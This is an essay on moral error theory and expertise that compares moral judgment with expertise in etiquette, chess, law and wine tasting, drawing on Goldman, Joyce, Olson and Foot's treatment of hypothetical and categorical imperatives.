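# Expertise without objective truth: etiquette, games, law and taste as models for moral judgment

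## How can a field have experts but no facts independent of people?

An expert in a field judges its questions better than most people do. Experts in geology or medicine can do this because they know more about rocks or bodies, which would be as they are whatever anyone believed. The facts in other fields depend on people. People made the rules of chess, the law and etiquette, and a wine is good because of its effect on those who drink it. Yet some people still judge these matters better than others. Philosophers have compared moral judgment with judgment in each of these fields. The comparison matters most to moral error theorists, who hold that there are no moral facts. If they are right, nobody can be good at moral judgment in the way that a geologist is good at geology, but someone might still be good at it in the way that people are good at etiquette, games, law or taste.

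Two friends are laying a table for a formal dinner. One puts the water glass to the right of the wine glass, because she likes to reach for it there. The other has waited at tables for years, knows that it belongs on the left, and moves it.

At a chess club, a beginner moves his queen next to the enemy king and announces checkmate. A stronger player walking past notices that no other piece protects the queen, so the king can take it and the game goes on.

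A driver reaches a stop sign at an empty crossroads, slows to walking pace and rolls through. He thinks he has obeyed the law, since he looked both ways and nobody was coming. His passenger, a lawyer, tells him he has broken it, because the law requires a full stop even when there is no traffic.

At a wine tasting, a man who has seen the price list praises the more expensive of two reds. The woman next to him, who has not seen it, remarks that the expensive wine's flavour vanishes almost at once, while the cheaper one's lasts and changes. The other guests taste both wines again and find the same.

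We can pick out the better judge in each case without a theory, but it is harder to say what that judge is right about.

### Three kinds of fact

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, which surveys views on which moral facts either do not exist or depend on us, starts with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1000. The diamond would still be carbon if everyone thought otherwise, so its composition is a mind-independent fact, one that holds whatever anyone thinks, feels or agrees. Its price depends on people, because the diamond would be worth more than $1000 if everyone thought it was.

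Facts can depend on people in two ways that matter for expertise. A convention-dependent fact holds because a group has adopted a rule or practice. For example, a ball that crosses a certain line counts as a goal because footballers play by rules that make it so. A response-dependent fact holds because certain observers would react in a certain way. A joke is funny, for instance, because people with a sense of humour would laugh at it.

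The water glass, the queen and the stop sign are like the football goal, because the friend, the club player and the lawyer would have been wrong if the custom, the rules or the statute had been different. The wine is mostly like the joke. The amount of acid in the glass is a matter of chemistry, so a trained drinker who picks it out has detected something mind-independent, but whether a lasting flavour makes a wine *better* seems to depend on how drinkers respond. Most real fields mix kinds of fact in this way, and the lawyer, for example, also needs to know whether the wheels stopped turning.

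The borders between these kinds are rougher than the labels suggest. Cars exist because people designed them, but a parked car goes on existing when nobody is thinking about it. Pain and happiness are states of mind, but onlookers' opinions don't determine whether a person is in pain. The encyclopedia also distinguishes three things one could mean by saying that goodness depends on the attitude of some judge, say Mary: that a thing is good if Mary approves of it, if she *would* approve of it in suitable circumstances, or if it *merits* her approval. On the first reading Mary cannot be wrong, so she has no expertise to gain. On the second she can be wrong when she is tired or in a hurry, and could learn to judge under better conditions. The third also leaves room for error, but its defenders have to explain what "merits" means without bringing back the sort of fact the account was supposed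 to avoid. The encyclopedia quotes Gideon Rosen's conclusion that every attempt to say what objectivity is has collapsed. The rough distinction is still good enough for checkmates and wine, and where it is hard to apply to taste, the difficulty is in taste itself.

### Truth without objective truth

Even if both players had believed the beginner, shaken hands and gone home, the position would not have been checkmate. Checkmate is by definition a position in which the attacked king has no escape, and this king could have taken the queen. Chess differs in this respect from the price of a diamond, although both depend on people. If all the buyers and sellers change their minds about what a diamond is worth, its price changes too. Chess players as a group can change the rules, but as long as they keep them, they can't change what the rules imply about a given position, so an entire club could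 be wrong about whether a position is checkmate.

So "there are no objective truths in this field" does not mean "there are no truths in this field". John Mackie, the Australian philosopher who gave error theory its name, made the point himself in *Ethics* (1977). He denied that there are objective values, and he allowed that plenty of evaluations are true or false anyway. His examples are skating championships and flower shows: given a sufficiently definite standard, it is an objective question whether a contestant has met it. (A standard is any set of rules or norms by which one can judge an act or a work correct or incorrect.)

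Much depends on whether a field's standards are "sufficiently definite". The rules of chess settle every position. The rules of etiquette and law settle many cases, but some cases arise that nobody had in mind when the rules formed. Wine drinkers probably have nothing that could be called a rule. Even a definite standard doesn't settle whether anyone should use it, just as the rules of chess determine who has won but not whether to play.

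A shared vocabulary and steady agreement about how to apply it do not by themselves give a group truths of its own. Joyce (2001), in *The Myth of Morality*, gives two examples. The Polynesian islanders whom European explorers met called certain things *tapu*, meaning that they carried a kind of pollution that spread between people by contact and could be removed by ritual washing. The islanders agreed on what was tapu, even in doubtful cases. European chemists agreed just as well about phlogiston, a substance they believed combustible bodies stored and released in burning, and they could point to a flame as an example of its escape. This agreement did not make their statements true, since phlogiston does not exist, and on Joyce's view nothing is tapu either.

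The club player's "that isn't checkmate" is true and the chemist's "that is phlogiston" was not, though both had a practice behind them and the agreement of their peers. Calling a position checkmate commits the player to nothing beyond the rules and the arrangement of the pieces, whereas calling something phlogiston committed the chemist to the existence of a substance that bodies store and release. Joyce calls a commitment like the chemist's "non-negotiable" and tests for it by translation. If a foreign people had a word much like ours but rejected one of our beliefs about the matter, and that were enough to make us refuse to translate their word by ours, then the belief would be part of what our word means. Joyce admits that the test will not decide every case, but it gives a fair idea of what one would have to show about the word "wrong".

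### Moral error theory

Moral error theory is the view that moral claims are attempts to state facts of a special kind, and that they are all untrue because there are no such facts. Joyce puts the argument for it in a general form with two steps. The conceptual step is to work out what a term means, so that a thing is F if and only if it has the features P, Q and R. The substantive step is to ask whether anything in the world has all three. If nothing does, nothing is F. Nothing has the features required to be phlogiston or tapu, and according to the error theorist, the same is true of moral wrongness.

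"Untrue" is more careful than "false". On one theory of language, "the present king of France is wise" is neither true nor false, because there is no king for it to be about, and some moral claims may be defective in the same way. An error theorist who denies that torture is morally wrong is not claiming that it is morally permissible, because on this view nothing has the property of being morally permissible either.

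Error theory is easy to confuse with two neighbouring views. Some philosophers, A. J. Ayer among them, thought that "stealing is wrong" only expresses disapproval and is neither true nor false. Others think that there are moral facts but that they depend on people, somewhat as the price of the diamond does. Error theorists reject both views. They think that moral claims are meant to state facts, but that the facts needed to make them true do not exist.

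The three main defenders of moral error theory agree on the shape of the argument but differ over which special feature moral judgments presuppose. For Mackie it was objective prescriptivity. According to Gerritsen's *Demystifying Normativity* (2022), he held that an objective good would have "to-be-pursuedness" somehow built into it, and that nothing has. His standing as the theory's founder is disputed. Lossau, in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, reads him as neutral on whether one can make a moral judgment without presupposing objective value, and the paper *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* denies that he was a moral nihilist of any kind.

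In Joyce's version, if someone morally ought to do something, he ought to do it whether or not he wants to and whether or not it serves his interests. So he must have a reason to do it that does not depend on his desires or interests. On Joyce's account of reasons, no such reasons exist, so nobody ever morally ought to do anything.

The philosopher Jonas Olson argues in *Moral Error Theory* (2014) that a moral fact would have to count in favour of an action in an "irreducibly normative" way. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes this to mean that the favouring does not consist in the action's satisfying a desire, complying with a norm or fulfilling a role. Olson finds this metaphysically strange, but he grants that an opponent may reasonably not. He therefore adds that we can explain why people think in moral terms without supposing that any such facts exist, so it is simpler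 to do without them. The reviewer fairly wonders whether the strangeness then adds anything to the argument.

The first step is the more vulnerable of the two. Part of Olson's evidence for it is that people keep arguing about morals with opponents who seem not to share their basic values, as if there were something for both sides to get right. Stephen Finlay replied that we rarely meet anyone who shares *none* of our values, so these arguments may rest on common ground. Gerritsen objects that the usual evidence proves too little. We do not take back "you shouldn't beat up that passenger" on hearing that the attacker would enjoy it, but we do not take back what we said about the water glass either. David Lewis, as the encyclopedia reports, thought that the matter might have no answer. He thought that strictly speaking nothing deserves the name of value, that loosely speaking something comes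 close enough, and that which way to speak is mostly a matter of temperament. The comparison with the four fields does not depend on settling this, because it concerns what would be left of good moral judgment if the error theorists were right.

### Two kinds of "should"

None of the three rejects the rules of chess. Olson sees nothing strange in the claim that an act is correct by some norm, because it reduces to a claim about what the norm requires. Saying that a chess player must not move a rook diagonally just means that the rules forbid the move. Joyce accepts etiquette in a similar way. He grants that some rules apply to people whatever they want, but adds that people may still legitimately ignore them. Moral requirements, as he understands them, are supposed to be rules that nobody may legitimately ignore.

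Philosophers use the term "formal normativity" for the "should" that any standard supplies, whether or not anyone has reason to follow it. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, illustrate it with a boy called Jacob, who writes down rules for everyone who enters his treehouse. If one rule is to speak in rhyme and Naftali comes in and speaks prose, it is true relative to those rules that Naftali should have rhymed, but Naftali may ignore this.

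Authoritative normativity is the "should" that concerns what a person really has reason to do, and that she cannot shrug off as Naftali does. McPherson and Plunkett use the case of a person who concludes that morality requires her to stay and help, while prudence requires her to take the money and run. She then asks what she ought to do, given both. She already knows what each standard requires, so an answer that only applies one of them, such as "morally, you should stay", would not help her. She wants a "should" that settles the conflict between them.

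Some philosophers doubt that she is asking for anything intelligible. Philippa Foot, whose comparison of morality with etiquette lies behind much of this debate, once wrote that such a use of "ought" "makes no sense at all", and Derek Baker finds that attempts to explain it mostly come down to metaphor or insistence. Gerritsen argues more moderately that norms can have real authority for a person, and that this authority can come from the person's own commitments. It would then give a reason only to people who have those commitments. Joyce and Olson take moral judgments to imply a stronger authority, which Gerritsen calls categorical and which would give everyone a reason, whatever they want. They think no such authority exists.

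Error theory does not reject formal normativity, and a moral code is a standard like any other. Joyce's European explorer can truly say that the islanders consider a thing tapu, as long as he speaks as an anthropologist. Similarly, an error theorist can say that it is wrong under a village's code to refuse a stranger water, and can know this better than the villagers do. It is less clear that such knowledge amounts to good moral judgment, since a swindler could also have it and might use it to cheat people.

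The first of two questions is which of the four fields best models a good moral judge's skill, if there are no moral facts. A good moral judge might be someone who has mastered a code, as a waiter masters the rules of the table, or someone whose responses are finer than other people's, like the woman at the tasting. Games and law suggest other models.

The second question is which of these models would allow an artificial intelligence to be the expert. The answer may differ among the four. A machine can apply the rules of chess without caring about the game, but it is much less obvious what would qualify it to judge wines it cannot drink. It is also unclear whether people would listen to it. According to the encyclopedia, people readily defer to experts about plate tectonics but are very uncomfortable taking a moral view on an expert's word, even when the expert is human.

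## What makes someone an expert, and does it require truth?

Some philosophers think a person is an expert only if other people regard her as one. Matt Stichter imagines someone loudly declaring himself an expert, and remarks that we can always reply "Only if we say you are". Alvin Goldman (2016) rejects this view in *Expertise*. A newcomer to a town may have all the abilities of an expert before anyone there has heard of her, and someone else may have the reputation without the abilities.

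Under Goldman's own definition, which he labels CAP, a person is an expert in a field if and only if she has the capacity to help others, especially laypeople, solve a variety of problems or carry out various tasks in the field that they could not manage alone. She may do this by passing on knowledge or skill, so a tennis coach can qualify as well as a chemist.

Goldman asks what enables an expert to answer questions correctly, leaving aside athletes and other performers here. He proposes that she has more true beliefs and fewer false beliefs about the field than most people do. He calls this definition TL1 because it links expertise to truth. A variant, TL2, adds that she must have a very substantial number of true beliefs. Goldman doubts that an astronomer who has just discovered a planet and knows three things about it is an expert on it, even though she has more true beliefs about it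 than anyone else.

He leaves it vague who "most people" are. The best physician of the eighth century had more false beliefs about medicine than an average physician has today, but he was plausibly still an expert for his time. The extra requirement in TL2 is more contentious. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* describes Emma, who belongs to a closed community led by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She knows far too little to satisfy TL2, but she can answer her neighbours' medical questions when they cannot, which is what CAP requires. Croce concludes that anyone who defines experts by the help they give laypeople should drop the minimum knowledge requirement. In his own view, experts are the people who can advance their field, whether or not they help anyone outside it.

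One might object to any definition of expertise in terms of truth that people sometimes call a man an expert because of his class or traditional position, without thinking his beliefs are correct. Goldman replies that such speakers are temporarily adopting someone else's point of view, which he calls "protagonist projection", a term he takes from Richard Holton. A European explorer who thought that nothing was really tapu might still have called an elderly islander the expert on it, and Goldman would say that the explorer was speaking from the islanders' perspective. But the explorer could also have been speaking for himself, as an anthropologist, and meant that the old man knew better than anyone else which things the islanders treated as tapu.

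### Ten moral claims

If moral error theory is true, TL1 gives an odd result about moral expertise. Suppose for now that ten basic moral claims are all false and their ten denials are all true. The claims include that people morally ought to keep their promises, tell the truth and refrain from torture. The believer accepts the ten claims, the denier accepts the ten denials, and the abstainer has never thought about any of them and has no opinion.

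All ten of the believer's beliefs are then false, all ten of the denier's are true, and the abstainer has none. Most people are like the believer, so the denier has more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people. According to TL1, she is therefore the moral expert.

The abstainer fails TL1 because he has no more true beliefs than the believer. Goldman's 2001 definition required only more true beliefs *and/or* fewer false ones, which would have made the abstainer an expert too. Croce, following David Coady and Oliver Scholz, argues that having fewer false beliefs is not enough. A herbalist who suspends judgment about everything in conventional medicine has no false beliefs about a new cancer treatment, but we would rather ask the oncologists who are testing it. Croce adds that having fewer false beliefs isn't necessary either, since researchers who put forward new theories may pick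 up more false beliefs than people who ignore the subject.

He would therefore count only true beliefs. Even so, the denier still has ten true beliefs to the believer's none. TL2 does not exclude her either, because she can add as many true beliefs as she likes by denying that it is morally wrong to whistle on Mondays, on Tuesdays, and so on. Goldman suggests in a note that we should compare beliefs that are important for understanding the field. That would rule out the denials about whistling, but hardly the denial that torture is wrong.

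This is a poor result, because nothing suggests that the denier is good at moral judgment. She reached all ten denials by a single argument, without having to think about promises or torture, and anyone else who accepts that argument can do the same. If a friend asks her whether to tell his dying father the diagnosis, she will answer that it is not the case that he morally ought to tell him, and also not the case that he morally ought to keep quiet, which does not help him decide. She satisfies TL1 but lacks the ability it was meant to explain, which is the ability to help with moral problems.

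Being right about whether there are any moral duties doesn't make someone a moral expert, even if most people get that question wrong. The question is about the nature of morality, and a person can answer it correctly and still be useless on particular cases. Similarly, someone who rejects every horoscope may be right about astrology without being good at casting horoscopes.

It is also doubtful whether the denials are true in the sense that TL1 needs. "It isn't wrong to break promises" would ordinarily mean that breaking them is permissible, which is itself a moral claim and so untrue if error theory is right. If every moral judgment is false, then the negation of each one is true, but the negation also looks like a moral judgment. The philosopher Charles Pigden calls this the doppelganger problem. An error theorist can repeat that her denials don't imply that anything is permissible. These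 beliefs would then be true, but they seem to be about morality only in the way that "there are no ghosts" is about ghosts. And if moral claims are neither true nor false, like the remark about the king of France, their ordinary denials may be neither too, in which case the denier has no true beliefs to count.

The scores change if we count beliefs about what some standard requires. We can read the ten moral claims, like the claim about the rook, as descriptions of a set of rules, and ask which of the ten duties belong to a particular village's code. Suppose seven do and three don't, and the believer now thinks the code contains all ten, while the denier thinks it contains none.

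| | True beliefs about moral duty | False beliefs about moral duty | True beliefs about the code | False beliefs about the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believer | 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Denier | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Abstainer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best judge is now a fourth person, who has lived in the village and paid attention, and who accepts the seven duties in its code and denies the other three. All ten of her beliefs are true, and she had to learn something about each duty to reach them. She can also tell a newcomer what the villagers will expect of him, so she satisfies both TL1 and CAP. But she is an expert only on this village's code. The next village may have a different code and a different expert, and neither definition helps anyone decide which code to live by.

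### Evidence in place of truth

Goldman also considers defining experts by their evidence, without reference to whether their beliefs are true. Under the definition he labels E1, an expert has substantially more or better evidence about the field than most people in the comparison class. Under E2, she has more or better evidence and also regularly adjusts the strength of her beliefs to fit it. He prefers definitions in terms of truth, because people consult experts to get true answers. He also worries that there may be several systems for assessing evidence, and that a belief justified under one could be unjustified under another. He thinks an advocate of E1 or E2 could reply that reasonable systems overlap enough to leave plenty of clear cases.

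Defining expertise in terms of evidence may not avoid the poor result. If the arguments for error theory are good, a person who studies them and adjusts her beliefs accordingly will become a denier, and E2 will favour her just as TL1 did. Error theorists may have a worse problem, since some critics think they are not entitled to speak of better evidence at all.

Philosophers call this criticism the parity argument, and the best-known version is Terence Cuneo's. Murphy (2020), in *Why Epistemic Reductionism Won't Save the Moral Error Theorist*, illustrates it with a departure board that lists a train for 08:25. The board gives a traveller a reason to believe the train leaves then, whether or not she wants to believe it. If someone rejects evolution and says he doesn't care about evidence, we think he should believe it anyway, much as we think a liar who doesn't care about morality should not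 have lied. So if no reasons hold regardless of what people want, there seem to be no reasons to believe anything, including error theory. Zhou and Borchert (2023), in *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument*, state the argument in reverse. Norms of evidence exist and apply to people whatever they want, so error theorists cannot reject moral norms merely because those norms would have to apply in the same way.

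Olson, one of the three error theorists, has replied in two ways. In his 2014 book he accepted that reasons for belief have no more special authority than moral reasons do. He argued that this is less alarming than it sounds, because we can still say that a belief breaks the norms of some activity or frustrates some desire. By 2018 he thought that reasons for belief and moral reasons differ. He argued that forming beliefs has a function, as the heart does, and that this function is to help people find their way about the world by carrying largely correct information. On this view, to call something evidence for a belief is to say that a belief based on it would be well formed, given that function. Whether anyone has reason to keep their beliefs well formed is a separate question. If Olson is right, E1 and E2 need only the formal "should" that any standard supplies.

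Olson argued that moral claims can't be like claims of etiquette, because we can shrug off "it is bad manners to eat peas with a spoon" but not "it is morally wrong to cheat on your tax declaration". He thought the best explanation was that we take moral claims to have an authority that no mere standard could give them. Murphy replies that it is also hard to shrug off the claim that it is irrational to believe that Tony Blair is an alien. If Olson's explanation holds for the claim about tax, it should also hold for the claim about Tony Blair. Murphy also sees no reason why moral judgment shouldn't have a function of its own, such as helping people to cooperate, from which moral reasons would follow just as reasons for belief follow from the function of belief.

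Zhou and Borchert object that it is hard to say what the goal of belief is. If the goal is to avoid falsehood, the best policy is to believe nothing. If it is to gain truths, people would have the same kind of reason to breathe as to believe what is true, because breathing keeps them alive to learn things, but the reason to breathe has nothing to do with evidence. Christopher Cowie would keep the norms of evidence, despite their strangeness, because denying them is self-defeating. Zhou and Borchert reject this too, and compare it to a woman who disbelieves in ghosts and ghouls because both are spooky and nothing spooky exists. If scientists then establish that there are ghosts, she can't keep rejecting ghouls just for being spooky.

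The parity argument is a problem for anyone who wants to be an error theorist about morality alone, but it is less of a problem for Goldman's definitions. We can say that a geologist has better evidence than a layman by the ordinary standards of evidence without deciding whether those standards have authority over someone who doesn't care about them. An error theorist who gives up authoritative reasons for belief can still rank people by their evidence, just as she can rank chess players. But she can't say that anyone ought, in the authoritative sense, to listen to the better-informed person. Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory without Epistemic Error Theory*, suggests a narrower error theory, which would reject only reasons that rest on one person's standing to make demands of another. Reasons for belief don't rest on such standing, so this theory would not reject them.

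### Understanding and skill

Some accounts of moral expertise do not require moral truth. Severini, in *Moral Expertise and Moral Understanding*, argues that a moral expert has understanding rather than knowledge. This would explain why people are wary of taking moral conclusions on an expert's word, because stating a conclusion is not enough to pass on understanding. For Severini, moral understanding consists partly of something closer to feeling than to belief. It is also "non-factive", meaning that a person can have it even if what she understands is not true.

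Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce (2024), in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, divide understanding into two parts. The first is having the relevant information, and the second is being able to connect it, follow explanations that use it and apply it elsewhere. A historian of chemistry can understand phlogiston theory in this sense, even though the theory is false. She can explain how its defenders accounted for a candle going out in a closed jar, and predict what they would have said about a new experiment. In the same way, a person could understand the arguments about eating meat very well even if no moral claim in them were true.

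This looks promising for an error theorist, but the historian's understanding still involves truths, since she is right about what the theory implied and someone else could be wrong. She also understands only a theory, whereas a moral expert should be able to deal with cases too. Bina and colleagues discuss the abilities that Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu think a reliable moral judge needs: she reasons consistently, grasps moral concepts, knows the relevant empirical facts, is open to changing her mind, understands other people's situations and avoids bias. An error theorist can admire all of these. However, a biased judge is swayed by considerations that are irrelevant to the moral question, and without moral facts we need some other standard for deciding which considerations are relevant.

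Bina and colleagues cite discouraging evidence about philosophers themselves. In experiments by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, specialists in ethics were as likely as other philosophers to be affected by how a moral problem was worded. Niv (2021), in *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, calls it inconsistent to say that ethicists understand moral problems better than other people do but are no better at judging what is right. If that is correct, an error theorist who credits anyone with superior moral understanding must also say what it would be to judge better.

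Other philosophers think that moral expertise is a skill. Gilbert Ryle pointed out that someone could learn the whole theory of skiing and still be unable to get down a slope. According to Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a child starts with a simple rule such as "never lie", then learns to make an exception when the truth might get someone badly hurt, and eventually responds well to familiar situations without thinking of rules. Such a person may not be able to explain what she does. Bina and colleagues borrow the example of Julie, who is honest and kind and does the right thing in every situation. If someone asks her why, she may just shrug and say it was the right thing to do.

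We can easily tell whether a skier has got down the slope, but people disagree about what counts as success in acting morally. Bina and colleagues point out that someone whose habits her own society admires may seem harmful to a foreigner or to a later generation. The usual ways of recognising experts have the same problem. Goldman suggests that a layperson can check a weather forecaster by comparing each evening's forecast with the next day's weather, but no later observation would show that Julie had been right. Where people share a standard, as they often do about ordinary family obligations, Bina and colleagues think we can call those who live up to it more competent than others, even if they can't say much about why. An error theorist could accept this too, as long as the competence is relative to the shared standard.

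### Does a moral expert need the correct theory?

Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, sets a much higher bar, arguing that moral expertise consists at least partly in knowing the correct or best moral theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for example, a moral expert has to accept that the right action is the one that produces the most welfare, and appeal to this principle when she gives advice. Cholbi thinks of experts as people whose word we ought to trust in their field. On his view, a moral expert must know a good deal more than what almost everyone knows, such as that there is something wrong with deceiving people, and others must have good grounds for relying on her advice.

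Dien Ho argued that experts can do without the correct theory, because physicists do. Quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists. Cholbi replies that rival physical theories can often agree about what we will observe. In ethics the counterpart of an observation is a judgment about a particular case, and people usually go to a moral expert because they disagree about the case or don't know what to think of it. He also argues that a physical theory may be acceptable if its predictions come out right, but a moral theory is also meant to explain its verdicts. If utilitarianism implies that a doctor may sometimes hasten a dying patient's death at her request, for example, it is also meant to explain why the doctor may do this.

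Cholbi extends the argument to Jonathan Dancy's particularism, the view that there are no sound moral principles and that a consideration can count for an action in one case and against it in another. A particularist expert might judge every case correctly and still be hard to trust, because she could not support her advice by appealing to a principle or by showing that similar cases work the same way.

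If Cholbi is right and error theory is true, there are no moral experts, since there is no correct moral theory to know. He says that his account suits only views on which there are genuine moral truths, and he mentions "unicorn biology" as a field where it makes little sense to talk of experts. An error theorist can agree and look for the nearest thing to a moral expert. Part of Cholbi's argument would still apply. If the villagers face a case that nobody had in mind when their code formed, an adviser who knows only a list of duties will have nothing to tell them. She will need some idea of the principles behind the list. But it isn't clear that every adviser needs this. A newcomer could learn a lot about how to behave by watching Julie, even though she couldn't explain the principles behind what she does.

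### Four questions to ask of each field

Goldman mentions taste only once, in passing. In his example, Serena is looking for a winter coat and gets conflicting advice from two acquaintances about which shop is better. In a note, he allows that some readers may think coats are partly a matter of taste, and so not something on which we can assess expertise. He asks those readers to consider only warmth, durability and price. That is reasonable for his purposes, but it leaves open whether Serena's acquaintances could be better or worse judges of how a coat looks. To compare etiquette, games, law and taste, we can ask the same four questions about each.

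1. **What fixes the right answer?** For a geologist, it is the rocks. In the ten-claim example, the denier was the expert when moral facts were supposed to fix the answers and the attentive villager was the expert when the code did.

2. **Could all the practitioners be wrong?** Every geologist alive could be mistaken about the age of a mountain. If a whole community can't be wrong about something, then its best judge may simply be the person who is best at guessing what the others think.

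3. **How do we tell a better judge from a worse one?** Geologists can drill where one of them expects to find oil and see who was right. This is a separate question from what fixes the right answer, since there could be a right answer that nobody has any way of checking.

4. **Does the answer bind someone who rejects the practice?** A man who has no time for geology is still mistaken if he denies that his house stands on granite. A visitor who has no time for the village's code may break it without knowing or caring, and it is a further question whether he had any reason to keep it.

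## What does the expert in etiquette know, and is morality like etiquette?

Etiquette is the easiest of the four fields to start with, because hardly anyone thinks its rules would exist without people to follow them. It is also the field Foot compared morality to, and the comparison is easier to judge once we know what expertise in etiquette consists of.

### Knowing what people expect

Suppose Dr Rao receives a card that reads "Mr and Mrs Hall request the pleasure of Dr Rao's company at dinner". By an old rule, she should answer in the same form, writing that Dr Rao thanks Mr and Mrs Hall and has much pleasure in accepting. She could not work this out just by thinking about dinners. According to *Problem and Responses*, an online textbook chapter from LibreTexts, she has to recognise the "oughts" of etiquette as part of a shared practice.

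A book of manners could teach her the rule, but an expert also knows when it applies. If the Halls are old friends who sent the card as a joke about their new dining room, "see you Saturday" is a fine reply, but if Mr Hall is her new employer, the same reply may look offhand.

Customs can also conflict. Imagine Dr Rao grew up in a place where guests empty their plates to show they liked the food, and the Halls come from a place where an empty plate is a request for more. Both rules are clear, but neither covers a meal shared by people from both places. An expert might leave a mouthful and praise the food aloud, because she knows what the two rules are for. The village adviser likewise needs more than a list of duties when a new case comes up.

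Customs change without anyone announcing it. A club can repeal a rule by a vote, but a rule of etiquette lapses when people stop expecting others to follow it. If people no longer expect third-person replies to invitations, someone who learned the rule from an old book may still confidently correct others. While the custom is changing, some guests expect the old form and others find it absurd, so the expert has to know who expects what.

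All of this is knowledge of facts, mostly about what certain people expect and how they will interpret what someone does. The etiquette expert therefore satisfies Goldman's definition, since she has more true beliefs about the customs than most people. It doesn't follow that she or anyone else has a reason to keep the customs.

### Foot's argument

Immanuel Kant divided statements about what people should do into two kinds. Hypothetical imperatives tell people what to do because, or if, they want something. Categorical imperatives tell them what to do regardless of what they want. When Foot wrote *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* in 1972, even philosophers who rejected most of Kant's ethics agreed with him that moral judgments could not be hypothetical. She thought nobody had shown this.

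In her first example, we tell a traveller that he should take a certain train because we believe he is going home. We take this back if he turns out to be going somewhere else, if the train does not stop at his town, or if there is a better way to get home. The "should" depends on what the traveller wants and on whether the train is a good way to get it. The want can be a lasting one. Foot says that anyone who wants to be a respectable philosopher should get up in the mornings and do some work, even on a morning when the thought of being a respectable philosopher does not appeal to him.

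A moral "should" works differently. If we tell a man that he should repay a loan, and he proves that he has no wish to repay it and would gain nothing by doing so, we need not take back what we said. For this reason Foot calls this use of "should" non-hypothetical, and so far she agrees with Kant.

She then points out that the "should" of etiquette is non-hypothetical too. The rule about answering third-person invitations still applies to someone who considers it nonsense. Foot's other example is a club that keeps women out of its smoking room. If the secretary tells a member that he shouldn't take a woman in there, and then hears that the man is about to leave the club and doesn't mind what anyone there thinks of him, the secretary has no need to correct himself. The rule is enough to support the secretary's statement.

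If this usage were enough to make an imperative categorical, the rules about invitations and smoking rooms would be categorical imperatives. Kant's defenders would not accept that, so they must mean something more by "categorical". Foot thinks they mean that moral considerations give everyone a reason to act, whereas a person may fairly ask why he should bother about etiquette. But the usage shows only that moral rules apply to people who don't care about them, which is also true of the rules of etiquette.

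Foot looks for something else that might close the gap, and considers the suggestion that a man who ignores morality is irrational. On her view, a man acts irrationally when he defeats his own purposes, and a villain's crimes may serve his. He isn't inconsistent either, since he never accepted the rules he breaks.

Another suggestion is that we simply *have to* do what morality requires. Foot goes through the ordinary uses of "have to": a man has to go along if strong men drag him, someone with a bad cold has to stay in bed or suffer for it, and a nurse has to make her rounds at a certain time because of the job she has accepted. Kant's defenders mean none of these, since moral duty is not physical force, does not depend on a penalty, and does not end when someone resigns. Foot suspects that "have to" has no further sense. People teach moral rules far more strictly than table manners, and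 the teaching leaves us feeling that we cannot escape them. Someone can feel as if she is falling without believing that she is moving downwards, and nobody infers that there must be a special kind of falling. Foot thinks philosophers may be making that mistake when they look for a special kind of "having to".

Philippa Foot concludes that moral judgments have no better claim to be categorical imperatives than statements about etiquette do. People may follow morality or etiquette without asking why, but if they ask and find no reason, they may reasonably refuse.

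Her point about usage is hard to fault. The fact that we don't take moral judgments back isn't enough to show that morality has a special authority. Her treatment of the villain is less secure, because it assumes that a person's reasons depend on his own purposes, which many philosophers deny.

### Volunteers

Foot expected the objection that her view would destroy morality. For Kant, a truly moral person does what is right because it is right, not for an ulterior purpose. Foot accepts part of this. Etiquette and law require only that people do certain things, but morality also considers their motives, so a man who gives money to the poor to win praise is not charitable. However, Foot thinks Kant was plainly wrong that anyone who does not act out of respect for the moral law is pursuing his own pleasure or happiness. People can care about the suffering of others and simply want their good.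 Someone can act justly because he loves truth and liberty and wants every man to get a certain minimum of respect. He can be honest, even in the rare case where a lie would do no harm, because he wants to live openly with his neighbours.

An objector may say that Foot's moral man is good only as long as he happens to care, when he *ought* to care. The moral man can agree that he ought to, in the non-hypothetical sense. But that isn't why he cares, and stressing the word "ought" won't give a reason to someone who doesn't care. Foot thinks philosophers who rely on the word here are trying to give it "a magic force".

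Her last example is the German siege of Leningrad. Foot says that the citizens were not alarmed, as philosophers are, by the thought that only the loyalty they happened to share stood between them and the Germans. She suggests that we might have less reason to fear that people will desert morality if they saw themselves as volunteers who had joined together to fight for liberty and justice. She offers no evidence about what the citizens thought, and a state at war can also punish deserters. But the example makes it plausible that people can depend on one another's devotion to a cause without believing that everyone has a reason to share it.

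This answer also shows where morality differs from etiquette. Foot remarks that one could hardly be *devoted* to doing the correct thing at table. Her volunteers have an aim that they can serve well or badly. Whether a plan will relieve a famine depends on harvests, roads and prices, and everyone in a society could be wrong about it. A volunteer's good judgment therefore depends partly on knowing what will help, and this knowledge is more like a doctor's than a waiter's.

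### Is the extra authority part of what moral claims mean?

Error theorists can accept nearly everything Foot says about etiquette. Joyce distinguishes weak categorical imperatives from strong ones. A weak one applies to people regardless of what they want, because some institution has a rule. His example is the rules of gladiatorial combat, which a gladiator can break even if he never agreed to fight, though he may have no real reason to keep them. A strong one would give him a real reason to act, regardless of what he wanted or which institutions he belonged to.

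Finlay (2010), in *Errors upon Errors*, sets out the difference by filling in what each "ought" is relative to.

| Kind of "ought" | Written out in full | Whom it gives a real reason, on the view that Joyce and Finlay share |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | Given what she wants, she ought to do it | The person whose wants they are |
| Weak categorical | By the rules of this institution, she ought to do it | People who subscribe to the institution or care about what it serves |
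| Strong categorical | She ought to do it, full stop | It would give everyone a reason, but there are none |

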